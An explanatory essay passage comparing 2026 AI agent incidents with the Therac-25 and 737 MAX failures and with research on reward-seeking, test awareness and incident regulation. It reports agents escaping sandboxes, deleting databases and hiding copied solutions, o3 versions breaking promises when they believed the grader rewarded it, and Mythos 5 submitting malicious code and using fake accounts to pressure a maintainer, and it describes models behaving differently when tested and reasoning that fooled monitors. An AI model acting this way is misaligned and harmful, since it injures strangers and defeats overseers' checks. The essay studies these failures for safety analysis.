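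Those tens of thousands of incidents are not comparable to the six serious reports or the list of deleted databases, because they include failed attempts and some come from tests in which researchers try to provoke bad behavior. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, a company would need about 670,000 runs to record 10,000 incidents, and Mills's sources put the number of test runs in the hundreds of thousands or more. So the large total partly reflects how much the companies test. Most of the incidents had no known effect in the real world.

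Outside checks have been narrow. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the part of the Hugging Face incident that took place from July 7 to 13. Many of the key events fell in that week, but the first message on the improvised board dates from May 12, and the agents were still working their way into OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

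Victims cannot be relied on to report incidents either. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed Claude in their systems. Anthropic found out only because it reviewed old transcripts, some from April, after a competitor's disclosure. A business that runs agents without keeping or rereading such transcripts would have missed the same events. It would also have less reason to publish them, since no customer requires a company to announce that its agent deleted a folder that someone later restored.

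Other pressures raise the count. The security company Cyera sells protection against damage done by AI agents, and its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases that involved no attacker. Dramatic stories also spread before anyone has checked them. The OECD's monitor recorded "permanent data loss" in its AI-generated summary of the Replit case, although Lemkin had recovered his data. Statistics compiled from the monitor would include a loss that didn't last and miss many small accidents that nobody reported.

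Selective reporting therefore distorts the number of incidents in both directions, so nobody can calculate a trustworthy accident rate for agents from these sources. The evidence for individual cases is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic had little to gain from inventing break-ins by their own models, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The evidence for the Swedish case and the 48,000 files is weaker.

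### Has an agent's action killed anyone?

No death appears in the accounts of these incidents. The systems involved held code, files, statistics, test data and a television series, and could not injure anyone directly. The Uber test car in Arizona comes closest to a counterexample, but it ran a driving system built for one job, not a general model working through software tools.

An indirect death would be harder to recognize. In Panama, months passed before anyone connected the planning program's numbers with the patients' injuries. If an agent altered a dose in a hospital's records, the result would look at first like a doctor's mistake, and the hospital might not know that an agent had been in its systems. There is no sign that this has happened. Investigators would have one advantage over those at Tyler, because AI companies often keep transcripts of what their agents did.

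The lack of known deaths is evidence that agents' errors have been less harmful than the word "rogue" suggests. But that evidence covers a short period and mostly agents that worked on software and data, not on anything like medical equipment.

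## Do AI failures behave like ordinary bugs?

To fix an ordinary bug, engineers reproduce the failure, find the faulty code, correct it in every copy and test the correction. This routine suits the way conventional software fails, but AI models fail differently in several respects.

An AI model usually has no faulty line of code to find. At Yakima, one instruction in the Therac-25's program added one to a counter instead of setting it to a fixed number, and AECL could replace that instruction. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that were set by training rather than written by a programmer. A developer who dislikes the behavior has to train the model further, change its instructions or restrict the software around it. Engineers can find faults in that surrounding software, which is ordinary code, such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. Ordinary software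 can also fail without a faulty line, as MCAS probably did.

AI failures are also harder to reproduce. Once Fritz Hager knew which keys to press and how fast, he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AI model normally picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end differently. If a failure occurs in one run in five, an investigator who repeats the task ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it. The break-ins Anthropic found occurred in six of 141,006 runs, and an investigator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare. Ordinary bugs can be hard to reproduce too, as AECL's engineers discovered at Tyler, but the engineers were missing a fact about the input. An investigator of an AI model may have the complete input and still not see the failure again.

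Copies of a program share its faults. Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS, and every copy of an AI model has the same tendencies, though chance affects which copies fail on a given day. Suppose each copy of a model gets a random 20% of questions wrong, and a company takes the majority answer from three copies. Two or more copies will be wrong only 10.4% of the time. If every copy instead gets the same 20% of questions wrong, all three will be wrong together, and voting won't reduce the error rate.

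The biggest difference between AI failures and ordinary bugs is that an AI model can detect signs that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. The Therac-25 responded to the same keystrokes in the same way whether or not an inspector was in the room.

### From a missing rule to strategic deception

In *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), Yoav Hollander sorts AI failures by how closely they resemble bugs. Hollander is an engineer who helped develop a standard method for verifying computer chips, and the piece appears on the blog of Foretellix, a company that makes testing tools for self-driving vehicles. He imagines a medical AI that diagnoses patients, proposes or starts treatment, and calls in a doctor when necessary.

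| Kind of failure | What the medical AI does | Awareness and hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified reward | It marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this raises its score and nobody ruled it out | Neither |
| Wrong generalization | It is careful when a doctor is watching and cuts corners when none is | Neither |
| Motivated reasoning | It prescribes a needlessly expensive treatment that its reward favors, and believes its own medical justification | Perhaps half aware |
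| Knowing pursuit of reward | It cuts corners although its rules forbid this, because the reward is high enough | Aware, but hides nothing |
| Partial hiding | It cuts corners and conceals this where it expects a check | Aware, hides in some places |
| Strategic deception | It pursues an unintended goal over many cases and adapts to the tests themselves | Aware, hides systematically |

Hollander uses "bug" to mean a fault that engineers can find and fix by their usual methods, which is narrower than "any behavior the makers did not want". In that sense, a medical AI that misses a rare disease because its training never covered the disease has a bug but is not misaligned, while strategic deception is misalignment but not a bug. He classifies the other five kinds as both.

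Engineers can fix the badly specified reward by adding the missing requirement. The wrong generalization takes more thought to catch. In the AI's training data, doctors were mostly present in severe cases, so "be careful when a doctor is present" fitted the data as well as "be careful when the case is severe". Testers who vary severity and the doctor's presence separately will try a severe case with no doctor and see the fault. Testers can also catch partial hiding by probing many unusual situations at random until they reach one where the AI did not hide. Random probing fails if the AI behaves well whenever it recognizes a test.

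He argues that most failures seen so far are like bugs. He illustrates this with the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. In a business simulation, the model refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme but privately planned to match the cartel's prices. As a coding agent, it found a finished solution in a project's history and used it without saying so in its report. Anthropic's automated monitoring had not found any long-running strategic deception.

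"Most" is an impression, not a count. The six cases are invented, and Hollander calls his reading of the system card very tentative. A list of observed failures would also leave out any deception that worked. He acknowledges that when testers of an ordinary product stop finding new bugs, either the remaining risk is acceptable or their testing has got stuck. A highly capable AI, he adds, may also be adapting to the tests. He concedes that strategic deception may account for most of the risk.

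### Random errors or a steady wrong aim?

If an AI's failures are mostly random, the fear that it will steadily pursue a wrong goal loses some force. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how random the failures are. They split a model's error into two parts:

**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 milligrams. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first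 model and 1 for the second.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and long since overtaken by newer models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed problems in real software projects, and answered questions about safety, including one about being disconnected. Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

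The variance share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Since harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning were again more incoherent, though about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

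Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents, through unpredictable misbehavior, and think it less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This would be good news for people who fear an AI that carries out a harmful plan. It would also make some safeguards more effective, because averaging reduces random errors. When they averaged several o4-mini answers, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. But averaging doesn't work for actions like deleting a database, and Hägele and colleagues note that actions in the world often can't be undone.

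Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in their study. Its main tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that training had not rewarded the models for anything else. They worry that if developers specify the training goal badly, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about requirements flaws, which Leveson blames for almost all software accidents. The study also doesn't establish why longer reasoning brings more variance, so it is hard to know whether newer models have the same tendency.

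Another objection is that the formula counts rare failures as mostly variance, even if the model works steadily toward the same wrong end every time it fails. Suppose each run is scored as pass or fail, and the model fails in a fraction *p* of runs. Its average squared error is *p*, its bias² is *p*², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance share is 1 − *p*. A failure that appears in one run in ten therefore counts as 90% variance. Hägele and colleagues scored the coding tasks this way. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a different formula but found the same pattern with squared errors. The measure only shows how much results vary between runs, so it can't establish that the model was aimless within a run.

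A high variance share also doesn't make failures mild. If a model prescribes the correct 100 milligrams in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,000 milligrams in the other, about 99% of its error is variance, but one patient in a hundred gets ten times the right dose. Industrial accidents kill people without any machine pursuing a goal, and the Therac-25 treated hundreds of patients at Tyler correctly before it killed two. So even if Hägele and colleagues are right about how advanced AI will fail, their result does not imply that the risk is low.

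### Learning to please the grader

Some AI failures consistently push toward the same kind of outcome. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both produce the same behavior, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart.

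*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of one training run. That run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others learned the opposite. The researchers used training documents because a model given the same claims in its instructions might have disbelieved them or recognized a test.

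The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table gives the share of runs in which they broke it:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A late version's honesty thus depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would score well. The team found a similar upward trend, of varying strength, in 14 coding tests where the grader and the users disagreed only about style, such as which quotation marks to use. They also examined a version of a different model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Teaching it a new belief about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified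 model.

A fault that follows the grader's preferences this closely is not random. It also fits Hollander's advice to search a model's saved versions for the point where a bad tendency began to form. But o3 dates from 2025, and OpenAI did not release these half-finished versions to the public. The results show that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking, though not how much of it remains in a current model after safety training.

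Other evidence suggests that developers have some influence over how much their models cheat. The British government's AI Security Institute analyzed attempts to cheat in its hacking tests and found that every model it had tested cheated some of the time. It saw no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and inferred that cheating depends a good deal on how a company trains its model. If so, more capable models won't necessarily cheat more.

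### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and affected real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

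Ordinary failures of design and monitoring help explain the attack. AISI conceded that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behavior, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this case with the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. Better containment would certainly have prevented the attack, as it would have at OpenAI, but the lack of it doesn't explain why the model attacked a stranger. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

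In August, AISI was still uncertain whether the agent had believed it was acting in the real world. To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). A model on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. In some versions they also added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue from each version and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

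The additions changed its answers but not its behavior. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it stopped in 22 runs and continued in three.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison had the same problem to a lesser degree. They often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The wording of the question affected how clearly the models' answers conflicted with their actions. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the conflict was clear in Mythos 5 and in the Claude models Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The newest Claude model in the comparison, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

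Mythos 5 often justified its behavior by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument for this claim. For example, Mythos 5 pointed out that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many human programmers do. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the correct year. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, though random mistakes should have produced some.

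They call this "motivated reasoning", the same term Hollander uses for the AI that believes in its expensive treatment. They suspect that training favored models that reasoned their way to whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they couldn't test this because they lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training. They also started the replay from a run that had already gone badly wrong, so the 25 attacks in 25 runs don't show how often Mythos 5 attacks people in general.

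Mythos 5's behavior varied between runs but was persistent within one. By the variance formula, a failure in nine of 43 runs is 79% variance, which sounds like a hot mess. But in the worst run, the model took a series of different steps toward a single end, and in the replay it held to that end despite a good deal of contrary evidence.

### Better behavior or better recognition of tests?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios, several times each, to see whether they would attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Opus 5 in 1%. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, did so in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

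The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and its successor may be a successful repair, but the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic's and AISI's reports differ on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' better behavior. AISI says it can't confidently credit better alignment.

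Suppose a model recognizes 95% of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks 6% of the time when it doesn't recognize the test. Testers would measure an attack rate of 0.3%, a twentieth of the rate in situations the model takes to be real. A perfect score has the same problem. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, so the 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%. That bound applies to real use only if the failure rate there is the same as in testing.

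A model can also become more dangerous if it concludes that its targets are fake, because it may then attack in the belief that nobody will be hurt, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Models generally hold back when they conclude that someone is checking their conduct. They sometimes suspect a simulation during real work, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the company's internal use. They advise testers not to dismiss bad behavior just because a model described its surroundings as simulated.

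Measurements inside newer models suggest that they are more aware of being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses how Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. The awareness would be harmless if a model noticed every test but behaved the same way regardless.

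General tests had also given little warning about Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card had rated Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of most earlier Claude models. But in AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the attack more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The test may account for part of this gap, because Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it ran out of space in about three quarters of its runs. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

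### Systematic failure without a hidden aim

A skeptic could accept all of this evidence and still attribute the failures only to flawed requirements. MCAS also failed in the same way in both crashes, and it had no aim of its own, so a consistent pattern of failure doesn't prove that a system has a hidden purpose.

Hollander's experience with self-driving vehicles supports this view. He writes that deaths come from flawed specifications far more than from coding errors. In one case, a delivery robot stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a street crossing. No one had thought to specify that a robot doing nothing can be unsafe.

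The skeptic's account also fits the AI cases fairly well. If o3's training rewarded satisfying a grader, and Mythos 5's rewarded finishing tasks, each model learned what its developers rewarded rather than what they meant. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or for another purpose, so their figures are not evidence of a long-term plan. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was most likely trying to complete its assigned task. Neither study found a model of Hollander's last kind, which hides a goal and protects it from one test to the next.

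But a system without a hidden aim can still work around safeguards. Once the pilots cut the power to the stabilizer motor, MCAS had no means of looking for another way to lower the nose. Mythos 5 needed a maintainer's approval, a human check of the kind safety engineers rely on, and it invented people to pressure the maintainer. In the 100 scenarios, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such models could attack more often where attacking is easier.

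A model's written reasoning is a weak safeguard if it justifies the attack. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, the company's monitoring program would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. This also weakens the reassurance Hollander drew from the system card, because the finding of no strategic deception came from Anthropic's automated monitoring.

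The comparison with MCAS is weakest on testing. A more realistic simulator session could have exposed the danger before the crashes, since MCAS would have moved the stabilizer the same way no matter who was watching. If an AI model responds to signs of a test, the simulation has to be realistic enough that the model doesn't detect the test, and that gets harder as models improve. In 89% of its runs through AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated. AISI left it out of the main analysis of the replayed attack because nobody could be confident what its behavior there meant.

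## How quickly were deadly bugs repaired, and would AI's be?

People can expect testing to miss some bugs in AI and still be calm about them. They can argue that bugs have killed people before, that institutions learned from the deaths, and that the machines then became safe enough to use. Clinics resumed routine treatment on the Therac-25 in the summer of 1987, and Leveson and Turner, writing six years later, list no overdose after January 1987. Airlines have flown the redesigned 737 MAX since the end of 2020 with no known repeat of the MCAS crashes. Nobody had to give up radiation therapy or flight computers. This is the optimists' best argument, because they can accept that there will be failures along the way and still expect a good outcome. Whether it holds for AI depends on how long the institutions took to learn and what they had to work with.

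### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

- June 3, 1985: The first overdose, at Marietta. The clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him that it could not.
- July 26, 1985: The second overdose, at Hamilton. AECL blamed a switch.
- September 1985 to January 1986: A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic, Canada's radiation regulator and the clinic's lawyer each called for a device independent of the computer to check the turntable's position. AECL did not install one.
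- February 24, 1986: AECL wrote to the Yakima hospital that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused a patient's injury there.
- March 21 and April 11, 1986: The two overdoses at Tyler.
- May 2, 1986: The FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a repair plan.
- January 17, 1987: The sixth overdose, at Yakima.
- February 10, 1987: The FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment.
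- July 21, 1987: AECL issued the fifth and final version of its repair plan.

Just over 20 months passed between the first overdose and the request to stop. AECL's denials caused much of the delay by leaving each clinic to think its injured patient was the only one. AECL told the Yakima clinic that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about the one in Hamilton and faced a lawsuit over the one in Marietta. After the first accident at Tyler, AECL staff told the clinic's physicist that they knew of no overdoses. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990, after its audit office found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

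The turntable sensor that AECL declined to install would probably have prevented the last overdose, in which the beam came on with the turntable in the field-light position. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for the treatment on the screen but the beam settings were wrong. The Canadian regulator had also asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after certain dose errors, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing "P". That change might have spared the first man at Tyler his second burst.

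After the second Tyler accident, AECL sent clinics a letter telling them to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts, so that nobody could edit a prescription. The FDA objected that the letter didn't explain the defect or the danger. Clinics kept treating patients while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts of the repair plan. The FDA asked repeatedly for a test plan, which AECL didn't supply until November.

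According to an internal FDA report, AECL's quality assurance manager said that changes planned after Tyler but not yet installed would have prevented the January 1987 overdose. It's hard to know whether he was right. The most important change was a circuit that would cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, but it relied on ion chambers, and none was in the beam's path when the turntable was in the field-light position. Another change would have disabled the "P" key after most malfunctions, which would probably have halved the dose. The FDA evidently didn't think the plan was enough, since it now insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable as well.

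The final plan contained the interlock, the independent sensor and the cutoff circuit. AECL also corrected the two known coding errors and made 23 other changes to the software. An outside consultant inspected the code for the most dangerous functions and found no path to a wrong result in two of them, which controlled beam scanning and energy selection. But the code was so complex and the time so short that the inspection could not justify much confidence. AECL therefore decided to protect both functions with interlocks that worked without the computer. It expected to finish this hardware work in mid-1989 and the last software updates in late 1989 or early 1990.

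### The 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020

- October 29, 2018: The Lion Air crash.
- November 7, 2018: The FAA issued its directive to pilots, according to FlightGlobal.
- November 27, 2018: A Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that a fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish".
- December 3, 2018: The FAA completed an internal estimate of how many more planes would crash without a fix.
- March 10, 2019: The Ethiopian Airlines crash.
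- March 13, 2019: The FAA grounded the plane.
- November 18, 2020: The FAA lifted the grounding.

The directive warned of "possible impact with terrain" (U.S. House of Representatives hearing memo, 2019), but it relied on procedures crews already had. Boeing's official described MCAS to the union as "just a little bit of software". He also rejected the criticism that one failed part could defeat the system, because he counted the trained pilot as part of it.

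The FAA estimated that without a fix, a future fleet of 4,800 planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the directive in force. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which obtained the estimate, gives the period as 30 years, while Good Morning America gives it as about 45. The FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly to an unwanted MCAS activation. Two crews had already faced such an activation on airline flights, and one of them had lost the plane, though neither had seen the directive.

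The FAA let the MAX keep flying and expected Boeing's fix by July 2019. Its estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years, or one every two years, was for a future fleet of 4,800 planes, and far fewer were flying in 2018. Spread evenly, that is one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single plane. The smaller fleet accumulated roughly 100 years of service in the 97 days between the estimate and the second crash. By the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in that time was only about 1%, or 2% if the average plane in the forecast flew for just half of the 30 years.

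This doesn't justify the decision, though it is a better defense than the FAA's critics usually allow. If a plane flies 3,000 hours a year, the estimated rate was about 35 times the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The low figure also depended on a guess about how pilots would respond. If half of them had responded wrongly, the expected number of crashes in those 97 days would have been at least 0.5.

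Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX planes between the two crashes. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots learn about the revised MCAS by reading about it, the lightest form of training. The FAA agreed to evaluate this in a simulator on March 13, but the second plane crashed before then. By the evening of March 12, China, Britain, Germany and many other countries had grounded the MAX, but the FAA said that evening that it saw no basis for doing so. The next morning, Boeing showed the FAA that the paths of the two flights matched. Searchers had also found a part in the wreckage that showed the flaps were retracted, as they had to be for MCAS to act. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

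A later review by the US Department of Transportation concluded that the FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled staff who wanted a grounding, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. No MAX crashed during those three days. But the FAA required much stronger evidence to ground the planes than to keep them flying.

The repair took more than 20 months from the grounding, and most of that time was spent on checks. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes tests of what happened when parts failed. These went on until August 2020 because Boeing had redesigned the software to use both flight control computers at once. Airline crews flew the simulator, auditors compared the code with the safety requirements, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the training. A person could probably have written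 the first correction in six weeks, as Boeing's official said, but convincing several countries that the plane was safe took much longer.

### What the two repairs had in common

In both cases people died after the first warning, which came before five of the six Therac-25 overdoses and 157 of the 346 MCAS deaths. Both manufacturers first asked users to work around the fault, by taping over a key on the Therac-25 or throwing two switches on the 737 MAX.

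The lasting repairs reduced the software's control over the machine as well as correcting its behavior. The Therac-25's new circuits could stop the beam independently of the computer. The redesigned MCAS can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column, as the FAA directive quoted by Aviation Today (2020) requires. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* notes that little in MCAS had to change to make a false activation harmless. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 directive to pilots.

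Edward Miller of the FDA wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain every dangerous software problem in the Therac-25 was gone, but was confident the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe. This kind of repair suits AI agents well, because a company can take away an agent's permission to delete databases without knowing why it deleted one.

The people responsible for the Therac-25 learned from its accidents, but the lesson didn't spread reliably to other engineers. Leveson and Turner call the FDA's response impressive for an agency with so little experience of such devices, and the clinics' physicists organized, shared information and pushed AECL to add hardware. But thirty years later, Leveson found that engineers in medicine, aviation, nuclear power and weapons still often replaced hardware safeguards with software, or kept the hardware but let software control it.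 The first MCAS crash came a year after her article. Boeing had built a safer MCAS for its tanker, so the lesson didn't spread reliably even within one company. This is a serious problem for optimists, because AI agents will work in many industries at once, and most of those industries have had no recent accident to learn from.

### What AI agents have, and what they lack

Four things helped people stop and repair the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX:

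| What helped | Therac-25 and 737 MAX | AI agents at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A known fleet | 11 machines and 387 planes, with known owners | Companies know where the models they host run, but not where every downloaded copy is |
| A regulator able to stop it | The FDA and Canadian authorities, the FAA and its foreign counterparts | The EU has explicit powers, while the US has improvised |
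| Investigators with access | Clinic physicists, regulators and accident boards | Mostly the AI companies, and outsiders they invite |
| Physical evidence | Burns, films, wreckage and flight recorders | Transcripts and server logs, mostly in the companies' hands |

AI companies have some advantages over AECL and Boeing. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off every copy within minutes, or replace them all overnight, whereas mechanics had to modify the MAX one plane at a time. AI companies also often have transcripts, which can show more about a failure than wreckage can. When Therac-25 users asked AECL for a printed record of what the software had done, the company replied that the machine didn't have enough memory.

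But the company can switch off only the copies it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behavior, and no recall can force the owner of a copy to delete it. Quick updates are also risky, because a retrained model may behave differently in thousands of situations that nobody has retested, whereas the MAX's 20 months of checks covered a program that does the same thing each time. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, retesting may not reveal much.

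The EU comes closest to having an FAA for AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems.

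Those investigations may run into a gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, including the tests in which the agents escaped, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could stop a model that European customers use but might have no power over a more dangerous one that its maker is still testing, even though an agent in a faulty test environment can reach strangers' computers too.

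The United States has shown that it can stop an AI model quickly, but its rules for doing so are unclear. In June 2026, a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers both events. The FAA published the changes it required of Boeing and invited comments on them, but a company forced to withdraw a model has no comparable public standard to meet.

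Congress could create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would each do so within the Commerce Department. None was law in early December.

Rules on reporting incidents leave out some of the most useful warnings. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These incidents cover deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to report certain incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These include loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured, and some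 cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test meant to provoke deception.

Neither law would clearly cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server, looks around and leaves. The blown fuses on the Therac-20, which were the earliest sign of the error that killed two men at Tyler, wouldn't have met either definition. Both laws also put these duties mainly on the model's developer, but a business that merely uses an agent may be the only one to see it misbehave. Hospitals were in the same position before 1990. A regulator that receives reports of tens of thousands of harmless test failures may overlook the important one, which is a reasonable argument against reporting everything. A duty to report any unauthorized entry into someone else's system would be much narrower and would have covered the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

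### Resilience through ordinary policymaking

Kapoor and Narayanan made the broader case for relying on ordinary institutions in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it:

- responds to harms that people expect but that haven't yet occurred,
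- restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

An intervention that meets more of these conditions needs a stronger justification. They oppose trying to restrict access to dangerous AI abilities, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI needs no similarly scarce material. Open-weight models are also at most a few months behind the best. To restrict access, governments would have to license models, limit open ones and perhaps control research, and then do the same for the next powerful technology. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, all these restrictions could fail at once.

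Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report security holes, tested their software automatically and distributed fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They admit that the federal government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both sides of the AI debate support.

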